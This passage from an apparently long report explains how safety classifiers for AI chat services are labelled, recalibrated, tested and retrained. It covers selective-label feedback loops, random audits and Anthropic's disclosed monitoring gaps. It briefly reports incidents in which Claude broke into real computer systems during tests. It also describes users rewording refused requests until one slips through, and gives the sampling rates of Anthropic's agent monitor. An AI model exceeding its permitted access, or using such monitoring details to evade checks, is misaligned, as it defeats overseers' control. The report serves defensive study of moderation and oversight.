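- the chance the item had of being selected for review.

Suppose the example service decides to allow questions about how plant toxins work and prohibit only doses and delivery methods. Every earlier "violation" label on a question about how a toxin works is now wrong. If the records include the policy version, engineers can find those labels and ask reviewers to reread the items. Otherwise the next classifier will learn a mixture of the two policies.

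An output's chance of being selected for review determines how many outputs its label represents. If the service reviews half of the outputs scored between 0.5 and 0.9 but only 1 in 1,000 of those scored below 0.2, each reviewed output represents two outputs in the higher range and 1,000 in the lower one. Engineers need these selection rates to work out from the labels how common violations are.

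Operators then settle disagreements between reviewers, for example by adjudication, and look for labels that are wrong even though nobody disagreed. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI looked for wrong labels when training an early moderation model. OpenAI split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had each model score the half it had not seen. It flagged items where a model's prediction differed from the label. Auditors reread a random portion of the flagged items, and if more than 30% had the wrong label, annotators relabelled all the flagged items.

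OpenAI's team also found that auditing random labels told them little, because violations are so rare that an annotator who marked everything harmless would agree with the auditor almost every time. For each category of harm, they instead audited ten items that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the model had scored above 0.5. Auditors can find harmless items wrongly labelled as violations in the first group and violations that annotators missed in the second.

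The next step is to remove duplicates. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) describes a system that saves computing time by dropping images a language model reviewed on earlier days. Copies in training data can also distort what the classifier learns. If one attacker sends the same jailbreak 500 times, the classifier will learn that wording very well and other attacks less well. Near-duplicates and repeated phrases cause similar problems. One version of OpenAI's model treated the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful.

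Engineers set aside a test set before training and never train on it. All messages from one account should go into the same set, because an attacker's slightly reworded messages would otherwise appear in both the training and test sets and make the classifier look better than it is.

Recall takes many more labels to measure than the false-positive rate. With 10,000 labelled outputs from random traffic, engineers could measure the invented service's false-positive rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. Measuring a recall of 90% to within 3 points takes about 400 violations, and finding that many in random traffic would mean labelling 400,000 outputs. Most teams would have to use violations they already know about, which leaves out the kinds that nobody has caught.

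### Why a newly trained classifier needs recalibrating

Only 1 in 1,000 of the invented service's outputs is a violation, but engineers usually train on a mix with many more, so that the classifier has enough violations to learn from. It then gives scores that are too high for live traffic, because violations were common in the data it learned from. If engineers picked the violations and the harmless items at random from all the violations and all the harmless items, they can correct each score with:

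correct logit = classifier's logit − ln(training odds ÷ live odds)

The odds are the number of violations per harmless item. With 40% violations in training, the training odds are 0.67 and the live odds are 0.001, so the correction is about 6.5. An item that this classifier scores at 0.9 would have a 1.3% chance of being a violation. The invented service's existing classifier needed a correction of 3, which matches the formula's result for training data with about 2% violations.

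Reviewers mostly see outputs that the old classifier scored as suspicious, so their labels are not a random sample and the formula gives only a first estimate. A safer method is to fit Platt scaling to labelled items that the classifier was not trained on, weighting each item by the number of outputs it represents.

Operators have to redo any threshold they set on the old classifier's raw scores. Thresholds from the cost rule can stay the same, because the costs have not changed and the new scores are also probabilities. But the number of outputs between those thresholds will change, so operators need to check that the reviewers can still keep up.

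### How to test the new classifier on live traffic

During a shadow deployment, the old classifier still makes the decisions while the retrained one runs alongside it. To compare the two, reviewers need to read only the outputs that one flags and the other does not, because switching classifiers would not change the decision on the rest.

Suppose both classifiers flag 7,000 of the invented service's daily outputs. The reviewers read 1,000 from each of the groups on which they differ:

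| Flagged by | Outputs | Violations in the sample | Estimated violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old classifier only | 3,890 | 20 | 78 |
| New classifier only | 1,500 | 100 | 150 |

The new classifier catches about 72 more violations a day and wrongly flags about 2,460 fewer harmless outputs. Measuring this difference takes 2,000 reviews, which is one day's work for the team in the earlier example. The comparison does not measure how many violations both classifiers miss.

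A staged release then lets the new classifier make decisions for a small share of users, perhaps 1% at first. At the invented service, that means 10,000 outputs and about 85 flags a day, so a doubling of false alarms would be obvious within a day. But only about ten of those outputs are violations, too few to show a drop in recall. Early stages are therefore much better at catching a rise in needless refusals than a rise in missed violations.

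Operators also need to be able to restore the old classifier. They should keep it together with its calibration and thresholds, because each may not work correctly with newer versions of the others. If they restored the invented service's old classifier but kept the refusal threshold of 0.31 from the recalibrated scale, the service would refuse many of the outputs it used to send to review.

### How OpenAI chose what to label in 2022

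Labelling random traffic wastes most of the annotators' time. Of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. An annotator who read 10,000 prompts would find about four involving self-harm and one or two containing hateful threats.

Active learning reduces this waste by using the current classifier to choose which items people label next. OpenAI's system started with a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored every item. It then chose items in three ways:

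- at random, so that some of the training data still resembled ordinary traffic
- from items above a score threshold, which were likely to be violations
- from items with scores closest to 0.5, about which the model was least certain.

The system also limited how much any one kind of text could dominate, so a kind 100 times as common as another supplied only about ten times as many examples.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained a model on 6,000 labelled public examples, used it to score 500,000 items of real traffic and chose about 2,000 of them for labelling. They added these to the training data and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. They also ran the whole experiment with random selection. These are the shares of violations each method found, with the number that 2,000 labels would contain:

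| Category | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 1.49% (30) | 25.53% (511) |
| Violence | 0.48% (10) | 9.92% (198) |
| Self-harm | 0.09% (2) | 1.85% (37) |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% (1) | 0.67% (13) |
| Any category | 3.4% (69) | 40% (809) |

After three rounds, active learning had improved the model more than random selection in every category, and up to ten times as much in the rare ones. This makes sense, because a model can learn little about self-harm from two examples. But even active learning found only about 13 hateful threats per round, so OpenAI also used synthetic data, either written by a language model or built from templates.

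Some of the synthetic data corrected a specific mistake in an early version of the classifier, which labeled the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people or an object, such as "black blanket". They labeled the sentences about people as hateful and the sentences about objects as safe, so the model could not classify them correctly from the word "black" alone.

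The researchers compared models trained on three sets of data, each of which included the one before. The scores measure ranking on real traffic by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 from real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
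| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Labelled examples from real traffic helped much more than synthetic ones, even though there were fewer of them and the model had already learned from everything else. Synthetic data made the model worse at recognising graphic violence. In another test, adding twice as many synthetic examples as real labels, without checking them carefully, also hurt performance.

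Unlabelled traffic can help when a classifier has no labels from real traffic. The researchers used 100,000 unlabelled items to train some models to represent public examples and real traffic in similar ways. When the model had only public labels, this raised its self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once it had labels from real traffic, the same method added only 0.011.

This work was on a small model in 2022, and only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English. The researchers did not try to select for variety beyond the square-root rule because that would have taken too much computing power. But OpenAI still uses the basic loop. According to its June 2026 developer note, the training data for its current free moderation model, released in 2024, combines real data with identifying details removed, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic data.

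On OpenAI's public test set, the 2024 model scored higher than the 2022 model for harassment (0.832, up from 0.619) and violence (0.875, up from 0.737). The score for hateful content stayed at about 0.79, and the score for sexual content fell from 0.970 to 0.950. More rounds of labelling may have produced the gains, but OpenAI also changed the underlying model and some of its categories.

Active learning and a review queue can require the same reviewers' time for different cases. The queue should prioritise cases in which a decision prevents the most loss, while active learning selects those whose labels would most improve the classifier. Reviewing an output that the service will refuse either way prevents little loss, but the label may still be useful for training.

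### Google's few hundred expert labels

In 2025 Google reported a method that takes active learning further. It replaces very large sets of labels with a few hundred from experts, as *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes:

1. A language model with few or no examples labels a large pool of items.
2. The system groups similar items and looks for places where items labelled as violations overlap with items labelled harmless.
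3. Experts label only these confusing cases.
4. Engineers fine-tune the model on the experts' labels, look for new areas of overlap and repeat. They measure the agreement between the model and the experts with Cohen's kappa, and continue until it stops improving.

Google says this can reduce the training data by up to 10,000 times while the model performs as well or better. Going from hundreds of thousands of labels to a few hundred, however, is a reduction of about 1,000 times. Costs fall by less than that because experts are paid more per label. At invented prices of $0.10 per crowdworker label and $10 per expert label, replacing 200,000 crowdworker labels with 400 items each labeled by two experts would cut the bill from $20,000 to $8,000.

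The experts also have to agree with one another, with a kappa above about 0.8, for their labels to reliably beat crowdworkers' labels, according to KOCPC's *Google releases optimization method that can reduce the amount of data needed* (2025). If half the items are violations, a kappa of 0.8 means that two experts disagree on one item in ten, compared with one in four for the people who judged the replies in WildGuard's test set. Google's method makes high agreement harder to reach because it sends experts the most confusing cases. A team with a vague policy would probably need to clarify it first.

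Experts may also never see a whole group of violations if the first model confidently labels it as harmless, because the system then has no overlap to find. OpenAI's 2022 system included random items, which gave it at least a small chance of catching such mistakes.

### Rewriting the rules instead of adding labels

New labels help when the classifier misapplies a policy. If the policy itself covers too much, more labels will only make the classifier better at blocking harmless requests, so operators have to change the policy.

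Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution of the biology classifier that guards Fable 5. It described permitted uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms and lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

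With this approach, Anthropic did not need reviewers to relabel old conversations, and it could write examples of requests that nobody had yet made. Review decisions can still guide the work, because repeated mistakes in blocking lab results suggest that the rules are missing an exception. The main risk is that the generated examples will not resemble what people write. OpenAI's 2022 results are a reason for caution, although language models have since become much better at writing realistic examples.

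Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. But it did not publish how many such requests the old and new versions missed, and those numbers can't be worked out from an 85% drop in fallbacks. For example, if 1,000 requests used to trigger a fallback and 20 of them were dangerous, the new classifier would stop 150, which could include all 20 or only ten. Anthropic also did not publish its thresholds or the number of training examples, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became better at telling requests apart or just more permissive, though it probably did both.

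Retraining Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in June moved the boundary the other way. The retrained classifier stopped the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported, but produced more false positives in coding work. Anthropic announced the new version 18 days after suspending the model.

The new classifier's block rate of over 99% is its recall on that one technique, and is weak evidence of how well it blocks attacks that work differently. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false positives. These are a common problem with urgent repairs because examples of a new attack often resemble ordinary work, so a classifier that learns to block the attack will also block some harmless work. Adding harmless examples that closely resemble the attack to the training data can reduce these false positives, but collecting and checking them takes time.

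### Learning from each review as it arrives

The retraining cycle can take weeks, during which the classifier keeps making mistakes that reviewers have already corrected. CARE, the system that Zhang and colleagues present in *Careful Judge* (October 2026), starts using reviewers' answers much sooner. It leaves the original classifier unchanged and learns a correction to its scores:

1. Correct. CARE compares reviewers' past decisions with the classifier's scores and estimates how far off the classifier is for each kind of item. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar items need similar corrections and also estimates how certain each correction is.
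2. Recalibrate. It repeatedly leaves out some of the reviewed items, learns the correction from the rest and tests it on those it left out. The result sets the confidence that an automatic decision requires.
3. Escalate. If the corrected score is not confident enough, a person decides. CARE stores the answer and uses it to improve later corrections.

Suppose a hate speech detector gives a score of 0.7 to posts that quote a slur to condemn it, and reviewers keep finding these posts harmless. CARE might learn to subtract 2 from the logits of such posts, which lowers the score to 0.24. A post about football would get almost no correction, because it has little in common with the posts that quote slurs.

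Recalibration is difficult because reviewers don't see a random sample and the correction keeps changing. CARE therefore records each item's chance of going to a reviewer and weights the test results accordingly. It also leaves out different items in turn, so it can use every label for both learning and testing rather than reserving scarce labels for calibration alone.

In tests on driving, robotics, workplace videos and hate speech, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than other methods. The hate speech test used 7,054 responses written by language models, with a target of at most 5% wrong decisions. When CARE corrected Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, people had to decide 21.5% of the cases. They had to decide 54.0% with a system that calibrated Perspective's confidence without correcting its scores, and 31.8% with one that added a simpler correction.

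Most of the reduction in human review came as the system accumulated review decisions. People decided 41.4% of the first 500 responses and 16.8% of the last 500. Over the same period, the corrected classifier's error rate before human review fell from 14.3% to 9.4%.

The researchers repeated the test with seven other hate speech detectors. CARE cut the error rate of the least accurate detector, which was wrong 44.7% of the time, by 70.5%. It cut the error rate of another, which was wrong 15.3% of the time, by only 15.5%. A company with an already accurate classifier should therefore expect a smaller improvement. The average error rate of the whole system, including human decisions, ranged from 3.7% to 5.3%, so CARE slightly missed its 5% target with at least one detector.

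CARE treats every human answer as correct, which limits what these results mean for a safety team. If reviewers were wrong 5% of the time, their mistakes in the Perspective test would raise the system's error rate from 3.7% to about 4.8%. If they were wrong 10% of the time, the error rate would reach 5.9% and exceed the target. These estimates don't include the harm done by training on wrong answers.

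CARE's guarantee also assumes that new items come from the same stable source as old ones, but attackers deliberately change their methods. The guarantee covers the average error rate, which is of little use when violations are rare. In theory, CARE sends some items to review purely to learn from them, and selects these separately from the items it is unsure about. The researchers tested a simplified version that used a single rule for both.

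### Which flagged conversations companies may keep and train on

A service can retrain on a conversation only if it still has the text and its terms allow the use. Anthropic's terms differ for consumers and businesses. For people who use Claude's free, Pro or Max plans, the company may use flagged conversations to improve its detection of violations, including by training models for its safety team, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

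Users can't prevent this by turning off the general training setting. Wheeler (2025) pointed out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic may still process flagged content after a user opts out. The new terms took effect in October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The company's notice on model training is broader than its help page, because it lists conversations flagged for violating the usage policy as a source of training data for its models, without limiting their use to safety classifiers.

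Anthropic normally deletes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. If its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* An automated flag is enough, so these periods can also apply to false positives. At the invented service, about eleven in every twelve flagged outputs are harmless, so longer storage would mostly affect people who had broken no rule. These harmless conversations are also the most useful examples for teaching a classifier to raise fewer false alarms.

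When scores are kept longer than chat text, engineers can still count how many chats scored above 0.9 in a given month after the text is deleted, but they can't relabel those chats under a new policy or train on them.

Anthropic does not train its models on business customers' conversations unless they opt in or report material to the company. In June 2026 it began requiring even businesses with zero data retention agreements to let it store their conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, or longer if its systems flagged them. Only a small group of approved reviewers could read flagged conversations, and a log they could not alter recorded each access, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic kept the conversations to find misuse spread over many requests, not to collect training data.

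Banks, law firms and healthcare companies objected to the data retention requirement, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until customers could store the data themselves under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

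OpenAI had announced a similar system in August. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI's staff can't read the prompts and replies of eligible business customers, even when its systems flag them. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the suspected misuse, and it doesn't train on business data unless the customer opts in. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for human review and reports them as the law requires.

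An alert without text can't serve as a training example, so classifiers may learn mostly from consumers' conversations. But security consultants and drug researchers, whose legitimate work looks most like misuse, often use business accounts. A toxicology company that wants Claude to block fewer of its questions may have to send Anthropic the wrongly blocked conversations itself.

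## How training on reviewed cases creates feedback loops

Conversations can also be missing from the training data because the classifier released them. If a violation scores below the release threshold, the user receives it, no reviewer reads it, and it never gets a label. Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determined which cases were labeled.

### Why missed violations stay missed

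Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) described the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. Anyone who tests a prediction model on released defendants is testing it on people a judge already considered fairly safe. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same difficulty in lending and hiring. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, and an employer never sees the work of people it didn't hire.

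A moderation service has the opposite gap, because it lacks labels for what it lets through. Learning theorists call this kind of problem apple tasting, a name Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced in the 1990s. A machine sorts apples and can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. If it wrongly classifies all spotted apples as bad, it will stop tasting them and never get the labels that would correct the error. For a safety classifier, sending an output to a reviewer is the equivalent of tasting it.

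Moderation has an advantage over most of these examples because someone can often fill in the missing label later. Doctors who stop treating a patient with a brain injury can't find out whether that patient would have recovered, so *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses for the uncertain cases. A service that has kept a released reply can ask a reviewer to read it, but the invented service releases about 989,000 outputs a day, so reviewing them all would be difficult.

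### A new violation that reviewers hardly see

Suppose a new kind of violation starts to appear at the invented service 400 times a day, and the classifier flags only 10% of it. The service now has 1,400 violations a day, and the new kind makes up 29% of them. But reviewers see 900 of the old kind and 40 of the new, so the new kind is only 4% of the violations they confirm. (Reviewers make no mistakes in this example.)

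How engineers treat unreviewed outputs affects what the next classifier learns from these labels. Engineers need many harmless examples, and the easiest way to get them is to assume that everything the service released was harmless.

Suppose the 400 new violations closely resemble 9,600 harmless outputs, and the classifier flags a tenth of both. Of these 10,000 similar outputs, 4% are violations, so under the earlier cost rule they are worth reviewing. But only 40 of them have a "violation" label. A classifier trained on all 10,000 will learn a probability of 0.4%, which is below the calibrated release threshold of 1.4%. After retraining, the service releases the whole group:

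| | Before the new violation | After it appears | After retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations a day | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Violations flagged | 900 | 940 | 900 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,030 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| Recall | 90% | 67% | 64% |

The operators can't see the first and last rows of this table. They see precision rise twice and the review queue get shorter. If they test the new classifier on the 940 violations that reviewers confirmed, it will catch 900, for an apparent recall of 96%. The old classifier will score 100% on the same cases, because the test contains only violations that it flagged. The next round of labels won't contain the new violation.

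The engineers would do better to train only on reviewed outputs. Reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,000 similar outputs and confirm 40 violations, which gives the correct violation rate of 4%. The new classifier would then send the whole group to review, and reviewers would catch all 400 violations, although the queue would nearly double.

This works only if the flagged outputs are a fair sample of the group. If the classifier flagged those 40 violations because they contained the word "toxin", the new classifier will learn about that word but will have no reviewed examples of the other 360.

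### When statistics can correct selective labels

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers from selective labels by assuming two conditions. One is that labels are missing at random given the records, meaning that among cases with identical records, whether a case has a label is unrelated to what its label would be. Judges violate this condition because they notice things about a defendant that nobody writes down. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that it is impossible to adjust for unrecorded factors.

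A service meets this condition if it chooses items for review by score alone and keeps the scores. A service that also reviews items from user reports or staff tips may not meet it, because the reasons those items were chosen may not be recorded.

The other condition, overlap, is that every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. A fixed release threshold violates this condition because outputs below the threshold are never reviewed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why the standard corrections often fail even when no relevant information is missing from the records. If past decisions hid the outcomes for one kind of case, the corrections have no labels of that kind to adjust.

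*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes that when outcomes are missing, engineers can use experts' decisions as labels for the kinds of cases where experts almost always make the same decision. The paper tested this approach in simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a screener takes up the call. Almost every method did worse when labels were selective in this way, except a model that predicted the screeners' decisions, which exist for every call. Combining outcomes with consistent expert decisions worked best in all but one type of case.

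The approach helps little with chat replies that a classifier released automatically, because no expert judged them. Treating the classifier's consistent releases as expert judgments would repeat the mistake that hid the 400 new violations.

### What predictive policing shows about review queues

The best-known study of such a loop concerns police patrols. Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled software that sends officers to the areas where they have found the most crime. Their model uses an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two areas:

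1. Each day, the software draws a ball at random, and police patrol the area of that colour.
2. If they find a crime, the software puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour. Otherwise it just puts the ball back.
3. The next day's draw uses the new mix of balls.

Suppose patrols find a crime on 30% of visits to one area and 20% of visits to another (invented figures). Patrols sent in proportion to crime would go to the first area 60% of the time. In the urn model, however, the first area's share keeps growing until it receives practically every patrol. If the two areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split of patrols is equally likely.

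Including crimes that residents report reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues remove it by giving less weight to crimes found in places that the police were likely to visit. If the first area gets 80% of patrols, a crime found there adds a ball only 20% of the time, compared with 80% for a crime found in the other area. The mix of balls then settles at the correct 60%.

The result is a mathematical proof supported by simulations, and it doesn't measure what happened in any police department. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites separate work by Lum and Isaac on PredPol, a commercial system. They found that PredPol would send police mainly to predominantly Black neighbourhoods, where new arrests would then add to the data used for the next prediction.

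The urn closely resembles a review team that divides its time between several classifiers according to how many violations it has confirmed from each. A classifier with a slightly lower hit rate would gradually lose all its reviews, even if it was the only one that could detect a certain harm. Meta's ranking system guards against this by sending reviewers some flags from classifiers with a short record.

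The comparison with policing is weaker for a single classifier with a fixed threshold, because reviewing more of one kind of output doesn't require reviewing less of another. A classifier can also learn about unfamiliar wording from similar examples, whereas in the urn model, findings in one area give no information about the other. Safety teams can also go back and read replies released last week, which police can't do with streets they didn't patrol.

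### When the labels repeat the classifier's opinion

Reviewing more items doesn't help if reviewers copy the classifier, and people tend to defer to automated decisions. In the invented service, outputs with scores between 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.70, but only 10% are violations. Suppose reviewers see the scores, defer to the classifier on a fifth of these outputs, and judge the rest correctly.

The effect depends on what they defer to. If they treat the score as a probability and uphold 70% of those outputs, the share of "violation" labels will be:

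(0.2 × 0.70) + (0.8 × 0.10) = 22%

The next classifier will give these outputs an average score of 0.22. If reviewers defer to that score just as often, the one after it will give them 0.12. With deference w, the error left after n rounds of retraining is:

remaining error = wⁿ × original error

This kind of deference slows the correction but prevents it only if reviewers defer every time.

If reviewers instead treat any flag as proof of a violation, the share of "violation" labels will be 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.10), or 28%. It will stay at 28% as long as the classifier keeps flagging these outputs and reviewers keep reading them. The score of 0.28 will look perfectly calibrated against the reviewers' labels. Because it is above the calibrated refusal threshold of 0.25, the service will start refusing all 3,000 outputs a day, 2,700 of which are harmless.

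In a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, Glickman and Sharot measured a loop from people to a model and back (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024). In one experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were on average more happy or more sad. The two answers were correct equally often, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

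New participants then gave their own answers, saw the network's and could change their minds. When the network disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. The share of their own answers that were "more sad" also rose over the experiment, from about 50% to 56%. The loop can also work in the other direction, since people who worked with an accurate system became more accurate.

A model can amplify a small bias when it can barely tell the cases apart. If 53% of the answers in its training data were "more sad" and nothing else helps it predict the answer, it will be right most often by answering "more sad" every time. A model that returned a score of 0.53 would reproduce the bias without amplifying it. The danger is therefore greatest when engineers turn scores into yes-or-no labels and train the next model on those labels.

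The figures probably don't transfer to moderation, because reviewers have longer than half a second and can check a written policy. But the experiment shows that people can absorb a model's bias into their later judgments, so hiding the score on only some items may not make the labels on those items fully independent.

Using a language model to label its successor's training data removes people from most of the process. Suppose the first model catches 90% of violations, and each successor catches 90% of what its predecessor caught and nothing else. True recall falls to 81% in the second generation and 73% in the third, but each successor's recall measured against its predecessor's labels is still 90%. A test set that people labelled independently would reveal the decline. Claude's self-assessment training carries some of this risk because it rewards Claude for matching a stronger model's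 ratings.

### What users do after a refusal

Users also reword their requests in response to the classifier. If each version of a prohibited request has an independent 10% chance of getting through, a user who keeps trying will need ten attempts on average. In a run of ten, reviewers can see the nine that the classifier flagged but not the one that succeeded. The next classifier is then trained on nine more examples of wordings that the current one already catches. Recall on these attempts is 90%, even though the user got the answer.

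Harmless users reword their requests too. Suppose 100 people a day use the word "poison" in questions about plants, and ten of them have bad intentions. If 60 of the 90 harmless users learn to avoid the word after a refusal and everyone else keeps using it, the share of violations among questions containing the word rises from 10% to 25%. The classifier's own refusals have made the word a stronger sign of a violation. The effect is smaller if attackers also learn to avoid the word.

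Reviewing a sample of the messages released after a refusal in the same conversation would help with both problems. Reviewers would find successful rewordings much faster than by reading random traffic, and they would see which harmless questions people had to disguise.

### The contractor conversations that Anthropic did not log

Measuring these loops in a real chat service would require labels for conversations that the classifier released, which outsiders don't have. The closest public evidence is a set of failures that Anthropic disclosed. They show how long a problem can last where nobody checks, though they don't show a classifier getting worse through retraining.

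The largest example appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with Claude.

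The internal setting that caused this switched off logging as well as blocking, so the platforms produced no flags for eleven months. Reviewers would have seen the same thing if nobody had misused the platforms. If the setting had switched off only the blocking, flagged conversations would still have reached review, and someone might have asked why they were getting through. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, didn't consider the platforms as a source of risk.

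Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts in Anthropic's later search. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmful and legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

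This is reassuring, but the search also produced selective labels. People apparently read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the conclusion depends on how many harmful exchanges the model missed. Reading a random sample of the rest would have helped only a little. If staff had read 3,000 random exchanges and found nothing, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 were harmful. Among 133 million exchanges, that rate would still allow for about 133,000 harmful ones.

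Anthropic concluded that other gaps like this one were now more likely. It also raised its February assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

A second case shows how a targeted search can miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic looked for tests in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. But the AI-assisted search behind that scan had missed some transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

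### What random audits find

The most direct remedy is a random audit, in which reviewers read a random sample of traffic, including outputs that the classifier released. The invented service now misses 460 violations a day, so a random sample of 10,000 released outputs would contain about five of them, up from about one before the new violation appeared.

At 2,000 reviews a day, the service's review team would need five days to read 10,000 outputs. If they found five violations, the plausible range for all missed violations would be about 160 to 1,150 a day, which puts recall between 45% and 85%. That range is wide, but it would still show that recall has fallen below 90%, which the review queue could not show. About four of the five violations would be of the new kind.

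Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger obstacle than the small number of violations. If reviewers wrongly judge 5% of harmless outputs to be violations, as assumed earlier, they will report about 500 false violations alongside the five real ones. Having a second reviewer check every reported violation would cut the false reports to about 25, and a third would cut them to about one. This would add only about 530 reviews, but it depends on the reviewers making unrelated mistakes.

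We can also estimate how many audits are worth doing. Let N be the number of outputs released each day, T the number of days between new kinds of violation, and m the number of missed examples that engineers need before they can correct the classifier. L and R are the costs of a released violation and a review, as before. If the service audits a share p of its released outputs, the audits cost pNTR. About m/p violations get through before reviewers have found m of them, at a cost of mL/p. The total is lowest when:

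p = √(mL ÷ NTR)

Suppose engineers need 20 examples and a new kind of violation appears once a year. With L = 100 and R = 1, the best rate is about 0.24%, or 2,300 audits a day, which is more than the whole team can do. At that rate, reviewers would find the 20 examples in about 24 days. For insults, with L = 5, the best rate is about 520 audits a day. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long found a similar square-root relationship for tasting apples that the machine predicts are bad.

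### Sampling near the threshold and weighting the results

Operators can find more missed violations with the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily just below the release threshold. Suppose 300 of the invented service's 460 missed violations have scores between 0.05 and 0.2. The team splits its 10,000 audits evenly between that range and everything below it:

| Score | Released outputs | Missed violations | Audits | Violations found | Each one represents |
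|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 20,000 | 300 | 5,000 | 75 | 4 |
| Below 0.05 | 969,070 | 160 | 5,000 | 1 | 194 |

The team now finds 76 violations instead of five. But it can't apply the raw rate of 76 in 10,000 to all released outputs, because that would suggest about 7,500 missed violations a day. The solution is to weight each finding by the number of outputs it represents, which is the inverse of its chance of selection:

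(75 × 4) + (1 × 194) = 494

This is close to the true figure of 460. Developers can also weight the training data in the same way, so that the classifier learns from a mix that resembles real traffic. Ensign and colleagues use the same principle in their correction for patrols.

The disadvantage is that each violation found below 0.05 has a very large effect on the estimate. If the team happened to find none in that range, the estimate would be 300, and if it found two, the estimate would be 688. A single output wrongly labeled as a violation there would add 194 to the estimate. Sampling near the threshold is a good way to collect training examples, but it gives less information about the classifier's most confident mistakes.

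An operator can also vary the threshold itself. Some judges release more defendants than others, and Lakkaraju and colleagues used the lenient judges' cases to study outcomes that strict judges never see. A service could create similar variation by using a release threshold of 0.05 for a random 1% of its traffic. Reviewers would then see about 200 extra outputs a day from just below the usual threshold, including about three violations.

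Anthropic uses unequal sampling to monitor its own staff's AI agents. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates. One monitor checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions in common coding tools, 0.2% of other traffic in which the model uses tools, and 0.02% of everything else, though not consistently. At the 0.2% rate, the monitor has about a 1 in 500 chance of checking any given problem, so each one it finds represents about 500. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at that rate.

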